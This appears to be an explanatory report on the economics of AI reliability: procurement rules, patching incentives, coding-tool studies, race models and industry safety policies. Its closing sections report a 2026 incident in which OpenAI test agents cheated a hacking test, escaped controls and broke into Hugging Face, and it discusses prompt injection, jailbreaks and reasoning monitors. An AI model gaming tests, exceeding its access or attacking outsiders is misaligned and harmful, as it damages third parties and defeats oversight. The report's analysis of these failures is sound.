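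That same month, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce customer records. Google estimated that the theft exposed more than 700 organisations, including several security companies. Salesforce then disabled the connection. The attack closely resembled the one Opet had described, which suggests that his letter had not yet changed much.

Few customers have more bargaining power than JPMorgan, which planned to spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025. Yet Opet complained that companies had little choice but to rely on a small group of leading suppliers, many of which offer their software in no other form. The bank's continued purchases therefore don't show that it was satisfied, since a buyer may tolerate defects when every alternative has them. JPMorgan did refuse products when it could do so without losing a service it needed,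 as when it blocked outside AI agents in 2026.

### What governments write into their contracts

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) is the US government's general policy on buying AI. Vought issued the memorandum, known as M-25-22, as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common products with some AI built in, such as a word processor.

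The memorandum's strongest provisions concern testing. Agencies must test products before buying them, as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards, for example every three or six months. When an agency runs its own tests, it should keep the data from the supplier so that the supplier cannot prepare its model for the questions. The test data should also resemble the data the product will handle in use.

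It is weaker on new versions, where it only encourages agencies to make suppliers meet a performance standard before release, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. Each agency decides whether to set a standard and what it should be.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, has drafted a clause for large language models. The first draft required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI was truthful (GSA, 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The June draft simply required them to ensure it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the suppliers that objected to parts of the June draft. The complaints included its "unbiased AI principles"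 and its possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and indicate uncertainty. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $250,000 on a $1 million order.

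The government also gained the power to run its own automated tests of truthfulness and safety, and to suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. A supplier must report within seven days any change that materially reduces truthfulness or weakens the model's safeguards. The clause also overrides the supplier's own terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The threat of suspension probably gives suppliers a stronger reason to improve accuracy than a promise of reasonable efforts does, because a suspended supplier would lose sales no matter how hard it had tried.

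Large buyers don't always want more safety, and those with enough power to demand accuracy can also demand the removal of safeguards that get in their way. GSA's March and June drafts also barred models from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies, although suppliers would not have had to retrain their models (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Some of those policies protect third parties, for example by stopping a model from identifying strangers in photographs.

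The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offers public bodies contract terms for buying high-risk AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document. They require the supplier to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they protect the people the system makes decisions about as well as the buyer. The supplier must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, keep records, and let a person stop the system. But the supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

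The EU model clauses for AI procurement require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leave the details to an annex. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells pointed out that this annex is blank, and called the article on accuracy "an empty shell". The Commission could answer that no single figure would suit both a benefits system and a medical one. But a small town council may not know what to write in the annex and may rely on the supplier's suggestion.

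| Document | Accuracy required | Who tests | If the product falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Whatever the agency sets, if anything | Usually the agency, on data hidden from the supplier | The agency may require a return to the old version, if its contract says so |
| GSA clause | "Reasonable efforts" | The government may, using its own tests | The government may suspend the model |
| EU model clauses | "Appropriate" level, with details in a blank annex | The supplier, against thresholds set in advance | The supplier must correct it |

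None of the three documents sets a numerical standard. The two American ones let the government test for itself how often a product is wrong, while a public body using the EU clauses depends more on the supplier's tests and documentation. The American approach works only if agencies run the tests and stop using products that fail them.

### When Microsoft's customers lost patience

Microsoft's 2002 security programme is probably the best-known case of a software company changing course after customers had tolerated its defects for years. In the 1990s, Microsoft won customers by adding features and switched many of them on by default, which gave attackers more ways in. In July 2001, a self-spreading program called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software in less than 14 hours. Another, Nimda, followed in September. Gartner, a technology advisory firm,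 then told businesses hit by both to start looking immediately for alternatives to Microsoft's web server.

On 15 January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, sent employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows while about 8,500 people took security training, reviewed existing code and looked for flaws. Gates later said that this took nearly two months instead of the planned one and cost more than $100 million. That was about 0.4% of the company's revenue for the year, not counting the cost of delaying the next version of Windows for servers. In 2004, Microsoft began requiring security checks throughout the development of its main products.

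Embarrassment over the attacks and governments' growing worry about computer security after September 2001 also contributed. But customers' ability to leave mattered. Apache, a free rival, already ran more websites than Microsoft's server software did, so Gartner's advice was easy to follow. Windows had little competition on office computers, so hardly anyone could threaten to switch there.

The programme did not work at once. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft's reviewers had missed, which was also present in the new server version of Windows. Later products had fewer disclosed vulnerabilities. Microsoft counted 66 in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP, and three in SQL Server 2005 in its first three years, compared with 34 in the previous version. Such counts depend partly on how hard people look, and Microsoft had an interest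 in the result. More convincing evidence came in 2008, when Microsoft found the flaw that the Conficker worm later exploited. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on Windows XP but one level lower on Vista, because Vista's added defences made it harder to exploit.

Large customers also began asking for more secure software. In 2004 the US Air Force signed a deal for copies of Windows with secure settings already in place, after its chief information officer had complained that fixing software cost more than buying it.

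AI developers would find it harder to repeat this programme for wrong answers. Microsoft's engineers knew what many of the dangerous mistakes looked like in code and could search for them, but no one can read through a language model and remove its hallucinations. Developers can still review the software that connects an agent to a customer's files, much as Microsoft reviewed Windows.

The security fixes that Microsoft's customers wanted also happened to protect other people, because an infected server attacked strangers' computers as well as disrupting its owner's business. A bank that demands better answers from AI about its loan agreements does not similarly protect the next company that an escaped test agent might attack.

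## Does releasing software sooner mean more defects?

Releasing software sooner usually means more defects on the first day. Microsoft delayed Windows in 2002 to look for security flaws, and software companies often face a smaller version of that choice between waiting and releasing a product with some faults still in it. Whether customers end up worse off after an early release depends largely on how quickly and cheaply the company can repair the product, and some of the worst faults in AI products are hard to repair.

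### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; published in *Management Science* in 2006) models a company's decision about when to release software. An early release brings in money sooner. A patch, which is an update that corrects a fault, costs about as much to provide to a thousand customers as to a million, because each extra copy costs almost nothing to send. The more customers a company has, the more it gains by releasing a product early with bugs and patching it later.

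Suppose a company can release a program now or spend three more months fixing it. Three months' use of a faultless version would be worth $30 to each customer, but the faults would cost each of them $10, so customers who know about the faults will pay $20. The repairs cost $1 million before release and $3 million afterwards, because engineers then have to avoid disrupting customers' work. Releasing now earns $20 more per customer and costs an extra $2 million, so it is more profitable if the company has more than 100,000 customers. With a million customers, it raises profit by $18 million. A washing machine maker could not do the same if each faulty machine needed a $50 repair visit, because it would lose money on every early sale.

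The customers in this example lose nothing, because the price reflects the faults, and they gain if competition pushes the price below $20. *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a monopoly releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A monopoly's high price leaves it with fewer customers, which makes patching less worthwhile. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases it earlier than a monopoly would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the company spends more on patches. So a company that ships a buggy first version isn't necessarily neglecting its customers.

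Early release harms customers when they don't know about the faults. If they pay $30 for a program that would be worth $30 without its faults, and the faults cost them $40, each customer loses $40. Early release also harms customers when a patch comes too late to undo the damage, as with stolen data. It can harm people who are not customers too. If each copy does $25 of damage to other people before the patch arrives, early release does $5 more harm than good per customer, but the company still makes its extra $18 million.

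A patch also protects only the copies that receive it. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 8.4 million computers, examined the patching of 1,593 security flaws in ten popular Windows programs. A computer could stay vulnerable after its owner installed a patch if another program or an older installation contained the same faulty code. The owners typically believed they had fixed the problem.

Most AI products avoid this difficulty because they run on the developer's computers. The developer can replace a faulty version for everyone at once, unless it has let people download the model. *Patching the Cloud* extends the release-and-patch model to software that the seller runs, where the seller bears a larger share of the cost of defects. Bearing more of that cost should make the seller more careful, but easier repairs should tempt it to release sooner. AI developers' contracts weaken the incentive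 to be careful by leaving most of the customer's losses with the customer.

### Competition makes companies repair flaws faster

Competition can push a company both to release early and to fix its mistakes. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, studied how long software companies took to patch security flaws. Companies released patches an average of 52 days sooner when their rivals had the same flaw, because customers could compare their responses and punish the slowest.

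Companies that shared a flaw also had a reason to hurry even if they were not rivals, because the first patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against everyone else. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Companies with larger sales also released patches sooner, by about two and a half days for each 10% of extra sales, which fits the idea that a patch is worth more when it reaches more customers. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), the final version of the study, also found that both rivals and companies in other markets affected how quickly companies released patches.

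More competition does not always lead to faster patching. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined flaws in web browsers from 2007 to 2016 and found that browser makers patched faster when fewer companies dominated the market, although the benefit shrank when one of them became too dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so their makers compete on quality rather than price. AI developers charge most of their business customers, which makes them more like the companies in the earlier study.

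Both studies measured how fast companies repaired flaws, not how many flaws their products had at release. So competition could still lead to buggier first versions as well as faster patches, as in the two-company case in *Sell First, Fix Later*. The studies support the view that developers compete on reliability, but only for faults that a patch can fix.

### Can a developer patch a language model?

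If a web page fails to check a customer's password, an engineer can add the check, test it and be fairly sure the flaw is gone. A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct.

Prompt injection, an attack that relies on hidden instructions, shows the difficulty. An AI assistant reads its user's request and the text of an email or web page as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably tell which words to follow as instructions and which only to read. The developer can train the model to resist known attacks, filter the text before the model reads it, or use another program to look for suspicious actions. Each measure stops some attacks, but attackers can try other wording.

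Retraining can also change behaviour the developer did not mean to change. A newer version can be worse in some respects, as when GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

Limiting the damage is easier. A developer can let an assistant read email but require the user's approval before it sends anything. This is an ordinary software change that engineers can test. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying deletions, which should protect its customers' data from a mistaken command whatever the agent was trying to do. But restrictions make an agent slower or less useful, and customers buy agents largely because they work without constant approval.

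In the release-and-patch model, delaying a release is worthwhile because the company can use the time to remove faults. If nobody knows how to remove a fault, neither a three-month delay nor a promise to patch it later does much good. The developer then has to decide how much to let the product do while the fault remains. A buyer who accepts an early version's vulnerability to prompt injection, expecting it to be fixed like an ordinary software bug, may have to live with it for as long as they use the product.

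### What AI companies count as a flaw

Before a developer can repair a fault, someone has to find and report it. Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers how to report security flaws and which kinds the company will accept. Some also pay a reward, known as a bug bounty.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies chosen from Gartner's product lists. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and suggest that many of these companies are young and put growth ahead of security. Only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI fault.

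| Type of fault | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies nearly always accept reports of faults that expose customers' data or the companies' own intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept reports of harmful or false answers, although Piao and colleagues found that most publicly recorded incidents involving these companies concerned AI-generated content.

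Seven companies excluded some faults because they considered them expected behaviour. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, called some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Eight wanted more evidence of harm, and five excluded faults that researchers could not reproduce consistently. OpenAI's policy referred to problems that "cannot be fixed directly". Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. But a jailbreak can also harm people outside the session, such as the victims of scam messages that a fraudster gets a model to write.

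Companies can also disagree about the same fault. In September 2025 the security firm FireTail told Google that text invisible to human readers, for instance in a calendar invitation, could carry instructions to Gemini. Google did not treat this as a security bug because it considered the attack a way of tricking people. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot already had some protection against the same attack, so a partial fix was evidently possible.

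Companies have good reasons to leave some faults out of a bug bounty. Anyone can get a chatbot to make a mistake, and a company that paid for each one would receive endless reports. Developers also work on hallucinations through training, whether or not their disclosure policies cover them. Some policies accept a normally excluded fault if it lets an attacker change a victim's account or data, and Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse. Anthropic says it seeks reports about the safety of its models.

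Calling a fault expected behaviour makes a company less likely to track it, set a deadline for fixing it or reward the person who found it. Buyers' tolerance makes that description easier to defend. An AI company could hardly classify hallucinations as expected behaviour if customers had never accepted them.

### What happened when programmers adopted Cursor

AI coding tools allow a more direct test of whether speed causes defects, because they suddenly make software faster to write. The company that buys the tool saves time, but many of the people who suffer from the resulting bugs may be its customers.

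In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS later used. To identify adopters, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for files that tell Cursor how to behave, and found 806 projects that had added them between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and followed both groups until August 2025.

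Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If warnings about the code rose by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 15% in similar projects that did not, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 30%, because 1.50 ÷ 1.15 is about 1.30. This removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in open-source work. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption, which makes this assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

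Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, they added 28.6% more lines of code, but the number of separate updates did not change significantly.

The effects on quality lasted longer. An automatic checker gave 30.3% more warnings about possible reliability, security or maintenance problems, and code complexity, which measures how hard code is to follow, rose by 41.6%. Both increases were larger in projects where people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the updates.

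These warnings are not confirmed bugs, and some are false alarms. Most of the increase also came from the projects getting bigger. Once He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. So the defect rate per line may not have risen. But at the same defect rate, a program with 30% more code has 30% more flaws. Users are exposed to all of them, and a single flaw can be enough for an attacker.

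More warnings and greater complexity also slowed the projects down later, but not enough to explain why the whole gain in speed disappeared. He and colleagues think many programmers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. If so, these users were not very tolerant of its faults. Open-source volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, whereas a company's programmers may have to keep using one that their manager has paid for.

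The results may not apply to large companies with compulsory reviews and testing teams, since half the projects had three contributors or fewer. The tools were also early ones, as Cursor only made its agent the default in February 2025. The comparison group was probably using other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor rather than of using AI at all.

### Newer agents and the differences between them

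A later study used the same method on coding agents that work more independently. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), it found about 18% more warnings and 39% greater complexity, and both increases persisted. Projects sped up considerably if the agent was their first AI tool. Projects that already had an AI assistant in their code editor hardly sped up, but still had most of the decline in quality.

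*A Few Pages of Markdown* links a smaller loss of quality to instruction files that a team writes for the agent and keeps with its code. These files can tell an agent which tests to run or which parts of the program to leave alone. Teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways, so the files may not explain the whole difference. All the Cursor projects in He and colleagues' study had such files, and their warnings still rose by 30%.

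Which agent a team buys also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes proposed by five coding agents in real projects with changes proposed by people. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than agents as a group differed from people. The agents worked on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between them. But if much of it comes from the agents themselves, buyers who care about defects could get fewer by switching agents, which would give the agents' developers a reason to compete on quality.

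### Fast teams and unstable software

DORA, a research programme at Google, publishes the best-known surveys on software delivery. For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Ninety per cent used AI at work, but 61% never used it as an agent. Fifty-nine per cent thought AI had improved the quality of their code, and 10% thought AI had made it worse.

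According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the survey also found that teams using more AI released software faster but had more instability. DORA measures instability by asking how many releases fail and how many are unplanned fixes for bugs that users have noticed. This is consistent with programmers being happy with their own code, because each change can be as good as before while the number of changes overwhelms the people and systems that test them. According to TechTarget, DORA suggested that one reason for the extra speed may be that AI takes over routine coding and leaves programmers more time to release software.

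DORA nevertheless calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the best teams, nearly 40% of its sample, do well on both. That comparison shows that a well-run team can be fast and reliable, but not what happens when a particular team speeds up without improving its tests. Releasing often also differs from releasing early. A team that makes ten small, well-tested changes a day can find and reverse a mistake quickly, whereas a team that releases a half-tested product three months early cannot.

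DORA's next publication on AI, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), predicts that companies will temporarily become less productive and less stable after adopting AI, partly because programmers have to check so much generated code. In its sample calculation, the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. InfoQ (2026) explains that this rise is an assumption in the calculation, not a new measurement.

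Companies that sell tools to software teams have published more alarming numbers. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives the company's own 2026 figures, which other writers sometimes wrongly attribute to DORA: 33.7% more tasks completed per developer, 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more incidents per merged set of changes. If the first two figures describe the same developers over the same period, bugs per task rose by only about 15%. Faros drew on records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, but it sells software for managing these problems, and it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same companies using records like these.

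More recent figures, also from a vendor, suggest that teams are adapting. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that the share of runs that succeed on the main version of customers' code had recovered from a five-year low, and that teams were fixing failures there sooner. They were also running more checks each time. Most were not releasing software any faster, because unfinished work was piling up, waiting for people to review and combine it. Software can pass its tests and still have bugs, but the recovery suggests that the rise in instability was not a permanent result of using AI.

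Spotify did something similar after AI helped its engineers more than double the number of code changes they merged each month. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded by reviewing its quality controls, including testing and its ability to reverse bad changes. Spotify's customers can cancel at any time, and its engineers have to deal with any failures, so it has good reason to use some of the time it saves to check its code.

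### When AI does the checking

AI can find and repair defects as well as create them. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) reported that in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs.

An ordinary test runs a program on some inputs and checks the results. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, and another program can check that each step is valid. One new proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Formal proofs used to be so expensive that few companies attempted them. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

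Faster checking can make waiting the better choice, though it doesn't always. The company with a million customers gained $18 million by releasing three months early, because waiting would have lost it $20 million in sales and saved only $2 million in repairs. If AI lets it find and fix the same faults in one week, waiting loses it only about $1.5 million in sales. Fixing the faults before release still saves $2 million in repairs, so the company now prefers to wait.

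But suppose AI also halves the cost of repairs, to $500,000 before release and $1.5 million afterwards. Waiting then saves only $1 million, which is less than the company would lose in sales, so it releases the faulty version at once. Its customers are still better off than before, because they put up with the faults for one week instead of three months. The benefit may be smaller for security flaws, because attackers can also use AI to search for them and may need only a week.

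Proofs also cover only what someone has specified precisely. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody can do the same for a good summary of a loan agreement, so there is no comparable proof that a language model will always produce one. The same problem rules out a general proof that a model will never follow hidden instructions.

A proof about the ordinary software around the model could still help with prompt injection. If an agent can act only through a program that enforces its permissions, engineers could prove that the program never allows a forbidden action, whatever the model outputs. But the owner would have to choose the right permissions. A proof that Railway's system correctly enforced the permissions on PocketOS's access token would not have saved the database, because the token allowed the deletion.

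## What moves safety work at the leading AI companies?

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete to release new ones first. Faster testing tools may let them run more checks in the same time, but this competition can push them to cut back on testing.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is:

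- 1 if its own AI succeeds;
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds;
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever built it.

The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. For companies, e would be high if the winner took nearly the whole market.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

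s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and fiercer rivalry therefore both reduce precautions. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Close rivals have a similar effect. If all the teams know how capable each one is, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. When e is 0.5, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk doubles to 80%.

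The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as the best possible team gains from its skill, but when μ is 6, skill matters much more.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
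| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The table also shows that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. Public tests such as those by Artificial Analysis help buyers find the more reliable product, but also show each developer how close its rivals are.

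The model has no customers, and only one team wins anything from the market, so it is of little use for studying wrong answers, which a developer can correct after release. Its results also depend on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that hurts only itself, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster hurts everyone. A developer that expects its rival to take the same risk would suffer from a disaster whichever of them went first, so the danger doesn't affect its decision to race.

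Newer work reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot slow down on condition that their rivals do the same. Firms that can make such a bargain need to see whether the others are keeping it.

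### Shorter tests and late safety documents

Staff at OpenAI have described something like the race in the model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. Some of the people it interviewed blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A shorter test isn't always worse, but automated tests mostly look for problems someone has already thought of.

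Safety documents have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Customers started using both products without waiting for the documents, so the companies probably lost few sales because of the delays.

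Some developers' safety policies say that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

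In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead.

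A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's caution may prevent very little harm if a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons. But if every developer makes its safeguards depend on the others', the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Customers have little reason to object, because the risks these policies address fall mostly on other people.

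### When developers have held models back

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted products that they could have sold. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying that the model needed more safety tests, and released it in August. A company cannot take back such a model once people have copies. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. In April 2026, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

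OpenAI also gives approved security teams access to its models' hacking abilities for defensive work. It added Hugging Face to this programme after the July breach (OpenAI, 2026).

These decisions are easier to explain if a developer expects to sell to the same customers for years and fears the scandal a serious accident would cause. They don't fit a race in which the fastest company takes everything. But restricting a model can also help a company that is short of computing power, and announcing that a model is too powerful for general release is good publicity. Anthropic's founders openly say that safety attracts business customers, so the company has a commercial reason to be cautious where customers can see it.

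### The breach at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, began in an OpenAI test that customers could not see. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

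According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 700 agents joined the attack. They had found a way to cheat on the test and wanted to learn how its automatic marking worked, so that the cheating would pass. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
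|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | It let the work continue |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing its internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | It shut down and rebuilt the service, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | There was unusual activity on its network | It investigated, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

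The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents reached passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face replaced the exposed credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

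OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the incident did not affect customers' data or the products they used.

The opinion article *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of rogue agents hides decisions that people made. OpenAI's managers loosened the rules for some tests and restarted them two days after finding a serious compromise. The company took until 23 July to shut down the research models, and found one version still running on 29 July. OpenAI has conceded that early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says the leaders handling the July alert did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

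The public knows little about why the staff let the tests continue. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed warnings of May and June.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

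Governments reacted quickly. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, then subpoenaed the company (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

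Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit over the breach that tried to change how OpenAI develops its models. It sued in California on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions, a legal version of the economists' complaint about externalities. LASST asked for an order against further unauthorised access to other people's computers, and based its claim on having to divert work to respond to the incident. OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California filed its own suit in November.

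A court order halting development could cost OpenAI far more than compensating Hugging Face would. Florida's attorney general, whose wider case against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT, has asked a court to impose such a halt temporarily. Even a small chance of that order could justify spending a lot to isolate test agents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI delayed its main training runs, blocked access to the research model and restricted internet access from its research computers. It now runs high-risk tests inside two separate layers of network protection. It has greatly expanded the automatic monitors that check agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating or escape. OpenAI calls in staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

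OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It used such monitors on its coding agents before July, but had not extended them to most of its research. The breach therefore happened partly because OpenAI had not applied a precaution it already knew how to use. How much it would have cost to extend the monitors is unknown.

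When OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July, it had already begun imposing stricter controls, which it described as coming "at the cost of research velocity". The letter from the 15 states, the subpoenas and the LASST suit all came later, which suggests that they did not prompt the changes, though OpenAI may have expected them. The agents had also harmed OpenAI itself, knocking out one of its internal services and taking over a group of its research computers. Some of the new spending protects OpenAI's own property and would have made sense even if no outsider had been hurt.

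The delays did not keep OpenAI out of the race for long. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### Did the breach cost OpenAI any sales?

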